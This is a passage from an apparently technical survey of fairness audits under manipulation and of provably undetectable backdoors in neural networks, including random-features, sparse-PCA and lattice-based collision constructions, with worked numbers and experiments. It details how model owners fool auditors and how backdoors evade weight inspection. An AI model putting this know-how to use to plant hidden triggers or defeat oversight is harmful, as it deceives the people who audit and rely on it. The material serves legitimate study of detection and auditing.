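The bank at least holds a copy of the classifier, so the firm can't alter it after the tests. Many models instead run on their owners' computers and answer queries from outside. The owner of such a model can pass an audit without cryptography, because it can see which questions the auditor asked and then change the answers to all the others.

Researchers have studied this mainly for fairness audits. The usual measure is demographic parity, the gap between the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision, which runs from −1 to 1. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, defined a standard for robust audits. The model's owner declares which class of models it uses, and the auditor sends a set of queries $S$ and estimates the gap. The audit is $\epsilon$-manipulation-proof if every model in the class that gives the same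 answers on $S$ has a gap within $\epsilon$ of that estimate. The owner may then switch to any of these models, and the estimate will still be accurate to within $\epsilon$.

Choosing queries carefully can help a lot if the class of possible models is simple. Suppose the auditor knows that the model approves everybody above some income. It can ask about the middle of the income range, then the middle of whichever half contains the cut-off, and keep halving. Twenty such queries locate the cut-off to within a millionth of the range, and the owner can't move it further than that without contradicting its earlier answers. Twenty random queries would typically narrow it only to about a tenth of the range.

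This advantage disappears when the class is rich enough. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the class contains every possible labelling of the inputs. If the audit covers a share $a_1$ of one group and $a_0$ of the other, the models consistent with the answers have gaps that differ by as much as

$$2-(a_1+a_0).$$

With a tenth of each group audited, the difference between the two groups' approval rates can still fall anywhere in a range of width 1.8, out of a possible 2. The range is this wide because an answer about one person places no constraint on the answer about anybody else. The owner can approve all the unaudited people in one group and refuse all those in the other, or the reverse. Only the number of people audited in each group affects the width, so a random selection does as well as a carefully chosen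 one of the same size in each group. This holds whatever the auditor's computing power or skill. It also holds for an auditor that does not know the owner's class of models, since it has to allow for every labelling.

No real class of models can produce every labelling of a large input space. Godinot and colleagues therefore prove a version of the result for classes that can fit any answers on an audit set of limited size and still closely follow a chosen pattern everywhere else, as many large models can. They conclude that random sampling is again the best an auditor can do. However, their proof for this case gives a lower bound on the owner's freedom that depends only on the proportions audited, so a cleverer audit might still get somewhat closer to that bound than a random one.

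In experiments on three tabular datasets, models with more capacity left more room for manipulation. On two of the datasets, this room was still almost at its maximum of 2 for some models after an audit of a tenth of the data. The models that predict best on new data, which an honest owner would choose, were mostly easy to audit. But a dishonest owner could usually switch to the hardest class to audit in the same family of models and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the smallest dataset.

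Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, derive a lower bound on how much unfairness an owner can add after an audit of $B$ people. Let $M$ be the number of people whose verdicts the owner would flip if nobody were checking, namely those refused in the favoured group and those approved in the other, and let $s$ be the size of the larger group. The owner can widen the gap between the groups' approval rates by at least $(M-B)/s$, even if the auditor picks the $B$ people as well as possible. With two groups of 1,000, half of each approved, $M$ is 1,000, so after an audit of 200 people the owner can still widen the gap by at least 0.8. The lower bound doesn't reach zero until the audit covers 1,000 people, half the population.

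An auditor can do better if it can limit what the owner switches to. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider an owner that announces the class of its next model in advance. The auditor then searches that class for models that preserve the audited property. This search always works with enough samples if the class is finite, but for some infinite classes no number of samples is enough.

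The owner can also lie during the audit itself, instead of answering truthfully and cheating afterwards. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads that came up. They also calculate that in an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide an excess gap of 0.01.

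One defence is for the auditor to compare the owner's answers with what it already knows about the task. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fails if the owner also knows what the auditor knows. Some set of answers must be both fair and plausible by the auditor's standards, because otherwise the auditor could have condemned the owner without an audit. An owner that knows those standards can submit that set. If the auditor keeps its own labelled data private, the owner has to guess what will look plausible, and the auditor may detect answers that the owner has altered too heavily.

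The auditor can also hide the questions. In the protocol of Godinot, Azogagh and their co-workers, the owner commits to answers for a large pool of people, and the auditor retrieves a random selection of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which entries someone reads. The owner must then falsify answers across the whole pool. For a pool of 2,000 and an audit of 400, both evenly split, their formula gives 220 changed answers instead of two to hide the same 0.01 and pass with 95% probability. That many changes would be enough, but they don't prove that the owner needs so many. It does need at least ten to bring the pool's gap down to the permitted level, and an owner that stopped there would run a large risk of failing through an unlucky draw.

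Lies are easier to catch when the owner changes more answers. Suppose the auditor already knows the true answers to five of its queries, and the owner has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one. The auditor's chance of catching a lie is then about 2% if the owner changes two of 400 answers, and 37% if it changes 220 of 2,000. The retrieval method and some backdoors both rely on the learning with errors (LWE) problem being hard to solve. A fast algorithm for LWE would therefore expose those backdoors, but it would also let owners see what their auditors were asking.

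The auditor may not need a secret if the owner's lies are haphazard enough. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) gives an auditing algorithm that still works when the owner falsifies answers, provided that each answer has less than a 50% chance of being false given everything that came before. An owner that can lie whenever it likes need not stay within that limit. The paper also gives a minimum number of queries that applies even when the owner is honest. This minimum grows with the number of comparisons between groups that the class of models can change one at a time. For rich classes and an error of $\epsilon$, the minimum is on the order of $1/(2\epsilon)$.

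### What a passed test establishes

Random testing does establish one thing very well, which is average behaviour on a known distribution. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average over $N$ independent tests differs from the true average by more than $t$:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{measured}-\text{true}|>t\,\big]\le 2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

About 18,400 tests are enough to measure a model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on the model's size, how it works or who made it. A signature backdoor changes the verdict on so few ordinary inputs that the measured accuracy is correct with or without it. A weak overseer can run these tests as reliably as a strong one if the answers are genuine and the model stays the same.

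The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows all the time. Suppose each test has a one-in-a-million chance of including snow, the tester runs 100,000 tests, and half the buyer's trips are in snow. If a bad model always fails in snow and a good one never does, any method of estimating the buyer's risk from those tests will be off by at least 0.1 on average for at least one of the two models.

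Snow at least falls regardless of the car's weaknesses, but the customers of a profile-cleaning service submit exactly the inputs that the bank's classifier gets wrong. The bank's accuracy figure therefore does not apply to them, however precise it is.

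## Backdoors that efficient inspection of the weights cannot find

A bank that reads the classifier's code can find the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues designed a second backdoor that adds no code. The firm hides it in the random numbers that training uses anyway.

### A network with random weights

The construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. The network has a single hidden layer of $m$ units, called features, and the $i$-th feature is

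$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

Here $g_i$ is a list of $d$ weights, each drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, and $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training never changes $g_i$ or $b_i$. It only chooses the output weights $w_i$ in

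$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big),$$

whose sign is the verdict.

Each feature is a wave running through the space of inputs in a random direction. Adding a whole number to the inner product doesn't change the feature, so adding any half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5, shifts the wave by half a period and reverses the feature's sign. If the firm had a vector $k$ for which $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ was close to a half-integer for every $i$, adding $k$ to any input would reverse the sign of every feature and of their weighted sum, which would reverse the verdict.

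If the weights are drawn honestly, $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is about equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, and when there are far more features than input numbers, there is almost certainly no $k$ of moderate length that works for every feature. The firm therefore chooses $k$ first and then draws weights that fit it.

### A cloud sliced into layers

Plotted as points in $d$-dimensional space, honest weights $g_i$ form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. The firm draws its weights from the same cloud but keeps only points whose inner product with $k$ is close to a half-integer. These points lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $k$, spaced $1/\|k\|$ apart, where $\|k\|$ is the length of $k$. Cryptographers call the result "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are obvious when viewed edge-on, but the cloud still looks round from almost any other angle.

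Finding the layers is closely related to the Continuous Learning With Errors problem (CLWE). Its solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian point and

$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1.$$

The secret $s$ is a direction, $\gamma$ is a number of at least $2\sqrt d$, $e$ is a small Gaussian error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The solver has to tell such pairs from pairs in which $z$ is random and independent of $y$. If it keeps only the points $y$ whose $z$ is close to ½, it gets a layered cloud in the first case and a round one in the second. Anyone who can efficiently tell the two clouds apart can therefore solve CLWE. The backdoor's key is $k=\gamma s$.

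Such a key would change every number in the input. To change fewer, Goldwasser and colleagues put the layers in $d^{1/c}$ randomly chosen coordinates, where $c$ is any constant, and leave the other weights ordinary. For an input of a million numbers and $c=3$, the key changes 100 numbers and has length 20. The input itself has length 1,000 if its numbers are around 1 in size. But detection is then only as hard as a problem in 100 dimensions, not a million.

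### One feature, worked through

For the two-number input $x=(0.3,\,0.5)$, with $g=(1.1,\,-0.4)$ and $b=0.2$, the inner product of $g$ and $x$ is $0.33-0.20=0.13$. Adding $b$ gives 0.33, so the feature is $\cos(2\pi\times0.33)=-0.482$.

Let the key be $k=(2,\,-0.7525)$, so that $\langle g,k\rangle=2.501$. Adding $k$ to the input $x$ increases the cosine's argument by just over two and a half periods, to $2\pi\times2.831$. The feature changes from $-0.482$ to $+0.487$, almost exactly its negative. If $\langle g,k\rangle$ had been 2.2, as it might be with an honest weight vector, the feature would have changed to $-0.982$ and kept its sign.

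If every $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is within $\tau$ of a half-integer, each feature ends up within $2\pi\tau$ of its negative. When the squares of the output weights add up to 1, these errors leave the weighted sum within $2\pi\tau\sqrt m$ of the negative of its original value. The verdict therefore flips for any input whose original sum was further than $2\pi\tau\sqrt m$ from zero. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves the sum for every valid input at least a small margin away from zero, and they make the layers thin enough to keep the error below that margin.

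### What a detector would have to solve

The theorem compares two firms that run the same training code on the same data and differ only in how they draw the $g_i$. The overseer receives the data and every weight in the network. The firms may use any efficient method to choose the output weights, including methods designed to make the classifier resist small changes to its input. The backdoor is computationally undetectable if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers.

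The proof turns a detector into a lattice algorithm.

1. Take a set of points that is either a round cloud or a layered one.
2. Use the points as the hidden weights, and run the honest training code on the data.
3. Give the finished network to the detector.

A round cloud of points produces an honest network and a layered cloud produces a backdoored one, so a detector that distinguishes the networks also distinguishes the clouds with the same advantage, which would solve CLWE. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that an efficient CLWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. Even a detector that worked only on typical backdoored networks would therefore give such an algorithm for the hardest lattices. The proof also shows why seeing the data and output weights doesn't help the overseer, since anyone who has the points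 can produce the rest of the network without knowing which kind of cloud they came from.

So confirming that the firm ran the agreed code on the agreed data doesn't help the bank unless it also has some assurance about the random numbers, which a later section discusses.

### Why spectral tests fail

A spectral test looks for directions in which the weights, or the activity they produce, vary unusually. Such tests can catch some backdoors planted by poisoning, but they fail here because slicing the cloud hardly changes its variance. The layers are close together and follow the same bell curve as the original cloud, so their effects average out. For a key with 10 non-zero entries and length $2\sqrt{10}\approx6.3$, the variance along the key differs from 1 by less than $10^{-300}$, which is too little to detect with any feasible number of features.

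An overseer could instead try directions one at a time, looking for layers. With a key of length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, and looking along a direction three degrees off blurs them completely. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in $10^{120}$ is that close to the right one. This rules out guessing but not cleverer searches. To rule those out, the theorem relies on the hardness assumption. Some evidence for hardness doesn't depend on lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient algorithm can solve closely related problems using only averages over the samples, as many standard statistical methods do.

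### A key that anyone can reuse

To doctor any input, the firm adds the same key $k$. If a customer is refused a loan, buys a doctored profile and applies again, the bank can recover $k$ by subtracting the first application from the second. It can then doctor applications itself. It can also prove that the firm tampered with the network, by checking that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is near a half-integer for every feature, which would essentially never happen by chance.

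Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is non-replicable, like the signature backdoor, and also undetectable under white-box access.

### Hiding a direction of extra variance

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch another version for networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The network has one hidden layer of random weights and says yes if

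$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)>t,$$

where training sets only the threshold $t$. In the backdoored network the weights have variance 1 in every direction except a secret one, $\nu$, where the variance is $1+\theta$. The vector $\nu$ has length 1 and at most about $\sqrt d$ non-zero entries. The firm adds a multiple $\lambda\nu$ to an input to push the average up. It can turn a no into a yes this way, but not the reverse.

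If $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the ReLU outputs is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. An ordinary input of length 1 gives $\sigma=1$ and an average of 0.40. With $\theta=1$ and $\lambda=2$, adding $\lambda\nu$ to such an input at right angles to $\nu$ raises $\sigma$ to 3 and the average to 1.20. The same addition would raise the average to 0.89 in an honest network because it makes the input longer, so much of the increase is not due to the backdoor.

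The variance along $\nu$ is different, but principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, doesn't reveal $\nu$ when there are as many features as input numbers. In that case, the variances measured in an honest network range from about 0 to 4 by chance, so a direction with a true variance of 1.5 doesn't stand out. Because $\nu$ has few non-zero entries, an overseer with unlimited time could examine every possible set of them, but with 100 non-zero entries out of 10,000 there are more than $10^{240}$ sets. Detecting such a direction efficiently is the sparse PCA problem, whose hardness follows from the assumed hardness of planted clique.

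The guarantee is weaker than the one from CLWE. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) points out that a detector's advantage goes to zero as the network grows, but not necessarily fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense, so testing many models from the same firm might still expose the backdoor.

### The random-features backdoor in practice

The random-features backdoor had no reference implementation for four years. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built one in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using two standard Python libraries and no cryptographic software. Their main experiment used 64-number inputs, 1,200 features, a key with 10 non-zero entries and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored classifier was correct on 68.8% of clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for one without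 the backdoor.

Adding the key flipped 86.9% of verdicts. Under the theorem, it should flip nearly all of them, but it fell short because the layers were too thick. When Collins and colleagues made the tolerance a hundred times tighter, the key flipped 99.8% or 99.9% of verdicts, depending on how they generated the weights.

They then ran six statistical checks. Two tested whether the weights followed a bell curve, and one looked for directions of unusual variance. The other three compared the backdoored classifier with an honest one on its raw outputs, the share of each verdict and the spread of its confidence. None found a significant difference at the 5% level. The comparison of raw outputs came closest, with a p-value of 0.081. They also repeated one weight test and one behaviour test in ten settings, with up to 128 input numbers and 40 non-zero key entries. The smallest p-value was 0.076,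 and the backdoor did not become easier to detect as the key filled more of the input.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but weak evidence that it is hard to detect. None of the checks searched for layers, and the arithmetic above already implies that a test of variance would find nothing. Collins and colleagues also found no difference between two honest models, which checks for false alarms but doesn't show that the tests would catch a cruder backdoor. They chose the sizes for convenience and say their results are no evidence that the lattice problem is hard at those sizes. A skilled overseer might well find a key with 10 non-zero entries.

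They also did not try an overseer that adapts its queries to earlier answers, further training of the backdoored model, or smoothing, a defence that averages the verdict over noisy copies of the input. They did not examine stored inputs either, where repeated use of one fixed offset might leave a pattern.

The honest classifier in the theorem is easy to fool even without a backdoor, as one of their control experiments indicates. A random fake key flipped 48.9% of verdicts, because a long enough step carries each wave to an unrelated point in its cycle. Someone without the key could therefore expect to change a verdict in about two tries. Bogdanov and colleagues note that such a person can efficiently outdo the keyholder, a weakness that the next section's construction avoids. The real key has the advantage of working almost every time on the first try, without any access to the model.

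### Classifiers that somebody has already trained

Both constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues need hidden weights that training leaves random. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA version to pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The method changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network and leaves the much larger part that extracts image features unchanged.

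A proof of undetectability requires a definition of an honest model. For random features, the honest weights follow a Gaussian distribution, but a pre-trained model is one fixed set of weights, and nobody can write down the distribution it came from. Choudhary and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to some of the honest model's weights. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a hidden sparse direction. Telling these two models apart is as hard as sparse PCA, even for an overseer that has the original weights and subtracts them. The noise is needed to hide the direction, and the proof does not show that a backdoored model is hard to tell from the original model without noise.

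Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is enough. The noisy honest model gave the same answers as the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, so a sound detector ought to pass it, and must then pass the backdoored model nearly as often. Eggen and colleagues object that the backdoored model is no longer being compared with weights that occur naturally. This objection matters in practice because, if honest suppliers don't add noise to their models, a bank can refuse any model that contains it and lose very little. When the original weights are public, the bank can detect the change by subtracting them from the weights it received.

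The experiments covered three architectures and three image datasets. On average the trigger worked on between 60.8% and 99.6% of images, depending on the combination. Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, although one of them reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations. An accuracy test would sometimes have done better. For one network trained on photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 94.3% both before and after adding the noise, but averaged 85.2% with the backdoor. An overseer that knew what accuracy to expect could detect that drop with about 900 labelled images. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow ever wider, so it doesn't rule out detection at the size tested. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so the same test would have been much less useful against them.

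Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial noise by strengthening a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. In experiments on two architectures, the trigger made the networks assign between 85% and 100% of images to the chosen wrong class. They conjecture that the change is undetectable but have not proved it, because a proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights. They also assume that the overseer lacks the computing power, expertise or data to train clean models for comparison. A more capable overseer with access to the training data could train them.

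The same obstacle makes it hard to prove a theorem about ordinary language models, in which training changes the weights of every layer. Existing proofs for language models use obfuscation, which a later section covers, and require even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested the more natural goal of planting a backdoor in a network's initial random weights and having it survive training, but they did not show that their white-box backdoors could do this.

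## Backdoors whose planting leaves almost no statistical trace

An overseer with unlimited time could detect the random-features backdoor by trying every direction until the layers appeared. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a statistically undetectable backdoor, which even that search would not detect, but it needs a particular kind of network and a different kind of flaw.

### The flaw and the networks it affects

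Unlike the backdoors described so far, which let a keyholder change a verdict by changing the input, this one lets the keyholder change every number in the input and keep the output almost the same. Suppose the bank uses a network that turns each application into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares embeddings to find past customers who resemble a new applicant. The keyholder can write an application that differs in every field from a reliable customer's and still gets almost the same embedding. Bogdanov and colleagues call two different inputs $\delta$-colliding if their outputs are within distance $\delta$ of each other.

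The theorem applies to networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by an $m\times n$ matrix $A$ of random Gaussian weights, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Training never changes $A$.
2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much. For some constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the distance between two outputs is at least $\alpha$ times and at most $\beta$ times the distance between what went into those layers.
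3. The inputs are integers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma makes a random matrix a sensible first layer. Multiplying by $A$ nearly preserves the distances within any reasonably small set of points, up to a constant scaling, provided that whoever picked the points hadn't seen $A$. The set of all possible inputs is far too large for the lemma to cover, and $A$ fails to preserve the distances between some of them.

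The third constraint makes those exceptions hard to find. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) points out that $A$ has more columns than rows, so anyone can find a vector that $A$ sends exactly to zero by solving linear equations. Its entries are generally not integers, and rounding them spoils the solution. Scaling the vector up before rounding would fix this if the integers could be arbitrarily large.

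The second constraint ensures that any collision in the network comes from the first layer. No later layer may output fewer numbers than it takes in, because it would then have to give some different inputs the same output. That excludes a classifier that reduces hundreds of numbers to one decision, although the bank could still attach a classifier to the embedding. Ordinary language models don't qualify either, because training changes their first layer.

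### Choosing the key before the weights

The key is a vector $z$ with $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The firm wants $Az$ to be tiny so that adding $z$ to any input $x$ barely changes the first layer's output, since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$. The later layers can magnify this change by a factor of at most $\beta$. For an honest $A$, each entry of $Az$ is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size.

Finding such a $z$ for a given $A$ is believed to be infeasible, so the firm picks $z$ at random first. It then draws each row $a_i$ of $A$ from the usual Gaussian distribution, conditioned on

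$$|\langle a_i,z\rangle|\le\kappa\sqrt n,$$

where $\kappa$ is a small multiple of $2^{-n/m}$. This takes no trial and error, because the firm can draw an ordinary row and correct it. Suppose $n=4$, $z=(1,-1,1,1)$ and the row is $(0.5,-1.2,0.3,-0.4)$. The inner product is 1.6. Subtracting $0.4z$ gives $(0.1,-0.8,-0.1,-0.8)$, whose inner product with $z$ is 0. (To get the distribution exactly right, the firm aims for a tiny random number instead of 0.) In a row of 10,000 weights the inner product is typically about 100, so the correction moves each weight by only about 0.01. The firm then runs the honest training code on the remaining layers.

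### How close the matrix is to an honest one

$A$ does not have exactly the honest distribution, even though $z$ is random and the rows are Gaussian apart from one condition, because choosing $z$ first favours matrices that many vectors fit. Suppose honest training produces one of two matrices with equal probability, and three vectors fit the first matrix while only one fits the second. A procedure that chooses each of the four matching matrix-vector pairs with equal probability produces the first matrix 75% of the time instead of 50%.

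In general, let $N(A)$ be the number of vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s that satisfy the condition in every row. The firm draws $A$ with $N(A)/\mathbb{E}[N]$ times its honest probability, where the expectation is over honest matrices. The total variation distance is therefore

$$d_{TV}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}-1\right|\le\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2}-1}.$$

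If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the distance would be zero. What matters is how much that number varies.

Take $m=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\kappa=2^{-99}$. A given vector satisfies the condition in one row with probability $q\approx0.8\kappa$, so the average number of solutions is $2^nq^m$, or about $2\times10^{20}$. To see how much it varies, compare two vectors whose correlation is $\rho$, meaning the share of entries on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If one of them satisfies the condition in some row, the other is more likely to do so by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For two random vectors $\rho^2$ averages $1/n$, which gives

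$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2}\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}\big]\approx1+\frac{m}{2n}.$$

So the number of solutions varies by about 7% from one matrix to another, and the distance is at most about 0.035. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a bound of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 0.1 here, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. As with the random-features backdoor, the guarantee extends to the whole network because the honest code computes everything else from $A$.

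Summing the squares of all the weights is a quick test that comes close to this limit. Fixing a row's inner product with $z$ removes one of the $n$ directions in which the row could vary, so its squared length averages about $n-1$ instead of $n$. Over 100 rows, the sum averages 999,900 in a backdoored matrix and 1,000,000 in an untampered one, but it typically varies by about 1,400 by chance. An overseer that answers "tampered" whenever the sum is below 999,950 has an advantage of about 0.028. If tampering is as likely as not, it guesses right 51.4% of the time, and unlimited computing power could raise that to at most 51.8%.

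This advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as $\sqrt{m/n}$. The bank has only one network, but if a firm delivered about 2,200, each with a fresh first layer, and had backdoored either all of them or none, an overseer could add up the sums and tell with 95% confidence whether they were backdoored.

### How much the key is worth

A flaw that anyone could exploit would give the firm no special power. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the strength of a backdoor $z$ in a model $M$ as

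$$\frac{\min_{\text{efficient adversaries}}\|M(x')-M(x)\|}{\max_{x}\|M(x+z)-M(x)\|}.$$

The numerator is the smallest distance that any efficient adversary can achieve with a pair of inputs it chooses, given all the weights but not the key. The denominator is the largest distance the keyholder gets on any input. A strength above 1 means that even the keyholder's worst result beats the best that any efficient adversary can do without the key. The random-features backdoor has a strength below 1 because an outsider can outdo it. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this finding to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

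For the new backdoor, the strength is at least of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

With $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$ this is $2^{100}/1000$, or about $10^{27}$, before constants, logarithms and the distortion factor $\alpha/\beta$, which can weaken the guarantee severely. The networks use leaky ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a fixed amount, commonly 0.01. With that value, the proof has to allow for a hundredfold distortion at every layer. Ten layers then reduce the guarantee to about $10^7$, even if the weights add no distortion, and fourteen leave no guarantee. The real strength could be much higher, since the bound assumes the worst case throughout.

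The numerator depends on a gap between the vectors that exist and those anyone can find. In the example, some vectors come out of the first layer about $10^{30}$ times shorter than a typical vector of the same length would. In their 2025 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that shortens a vector by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/m}$, or 10 here, ignoring constants. They also prove that an efficient algorithm that did much better than $\sqrt n$, or 100, would solve standard lattice problems in the worst case. A better algorithm might raise the factor from 10 to 100, but the key would still give a far larger one.

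Their proof builds on Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*. The reduction starts with any lattice and uses Gaussian noise to turn it into a matrix that looks completely random. If a solver finds a vector that this matrix shortens enough, the reduction converts it into a lattice vector shorter than the ones it started with. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan need the number of columns $n$ to be far larger than the number of rows $m$, and leave open the case in which $n$ is a fixed multiple of $m$.

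These problems concern unstructured lattices, and recent news about those lattices favours the firm. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of the four papers Anthropic released on 30 November support the security of lattice-based systems. According to CIRG, some of the findings strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured lattices.

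### Finding a flaw without finding a culprit

The lattice assumption is needed only to protect the key. The limit on detecting the tampering doesn't depend on any assumption, so it would hold even if someone found a fast algorithm for LWE.

With such an algorithm, or unlimited time, the bank could list all $2\times10^{20}$ or so vectors that the first layer nearly erases. It would then have a collision for every input, but an honest network would have about as many such vectors. A leaked email would not help the bank find the firm's key in the list either, because given the matrix, every vector on the list is equally likely to be the one the firm started from.

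In effect, the firm has arranged to know one of the flaws that the network was going to have anyway, so the first layer's weights are almost useless as evidence against the firm, however capable the overseer is. But an overseer that cares more about safety than blame can act without establishing what the firm did. It can refuse networks of this type, or insist on random numbers that the firm could not have chosen, which a later section covers.

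### What rounding leaves

Bogdanov and colleagues assume that every number has as many bits as the calculation needs, up to a polynomial in $n$. In the example, the entries of $Az$ are around $10^{-28}$, far below the rounding error of ordinary weights. If the firm plants the key in exact arithmetic and then stores the matrix as 32-bit floating-point numbers, the rounding errors in a row of 10,000 weights add up to about $2.5\times10^{-6}$. Adding the key then changes the first layer's output by about $2.5\times10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-27}$.

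That is still a very good collision, because someone without the key who changes a single input number by 1 moves the output by about 10, or 400,000 times as far. But with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the rounded key moves the output by about 1.7, which is about a sixth as far as changing one number does. Rounding during the additions would make both figures somewhat worse. A careful firm could choose which weights to round up or down so that the errors cancel, but the theorem doesn't cover this, and nobody appears to have worked out how hard it would be to detect. The random-features backdoor is less sensitive to rounding, since its inner products need only fall within a set tolerance of a half-integer, and Collins and colleagues could build it in ordinary arithmetic.

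### Two small experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the construction by training a network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, each $28\times28$ pixels. The network produces embeddings because a classifier with ten outputs would have needed a compressing layer near the end. Its frozen first layer has 256 rows and 784 columns. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was right on about 89% of test images, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the network can still learn something useful under the constraints.

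Changing each pixel by 1 is barely visible, so they made the images greyer to keep the pixel values in range, then added a scaled-up copy of $z$. The greying reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. In the example they show, the embedding of an ankle boot is much closer to that of its altered copy than to that of another ankle boot.

The experiment shows that the key works, but $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 at this size, so the theorem puts no real limit on a detector. An honest matrix with these dimensions probably contains no key that shortens distances by a factor of more than about 14. Bogdanov and colleagues say that they can make the colliding distances orders of magnitude smaller, depending on how undetectable the backdoor must be, but they leave calculating the total variation distance for later.

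They also compared the key with three search algorithms on single matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. The key outperformed the best of the three by a factor of 190 million to 390 million. However, they had set $\kappa$ to about $10^{-9}$, while matrices of these sizes without a planted key contain solutions only down to roughly $10^{-3}$ for 10 rows and 0.1 for 30. An overseer that found this key by exhaustive search would therefore know that somebody had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that such a backdoor is no longer statistically undetectable, but think it plausible that no efficient test can detect it.

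A smaller $\kappa$ can also make the key easier to find. The LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, will recover the key if $\kappa$ is small enough for the key to stand out from every other candidate. In tests with up to 50 columns and $n=\tfrac{10}{3}m$, LLL failed whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger matrices. But a well-resourced overseer could run it with more digits, so rounding errors offer the firm little protection.

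### The key as proof of ownership

The firm can also use $z$ to prove that it made the network. Once it publishes $z$, anyone who can run the network can check, without seeing the weights, that it gives nearly the same output on $z$ as on the all-zero vector. If the lattice problem is hard, only the party that drew the first layer could have produced such a vector.

Publishing $z$ also lets anyone make collisions, so the firm can prove ownership this way only once. To prove it repeatedly, the firm could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that one knows a secret without revealing it. Such proofs are often slow, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect this one to be practical because the check is simple.

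As with the signature check, a firm caught with a key could say that it was only a watermark. The bank could not easily use the key as evidence either. If the bank recovered $z$ from a doctored application, as it could with the random-features key, the firm could reply that honest networks contain such vectors too and that the bank must have found this one by searching. The bank would then have to show that it could not have found $z$ that way.

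## Obfuscated programs and the detection of triggers at run time

A bank that can't tell whether its classifier has a backdoor can still check each application as it arrives and set it aside if it is a trigger. This might be much easier than judging the whole classifier, because a customer who uses the backdoor gives the bank the input it could not find by searching.

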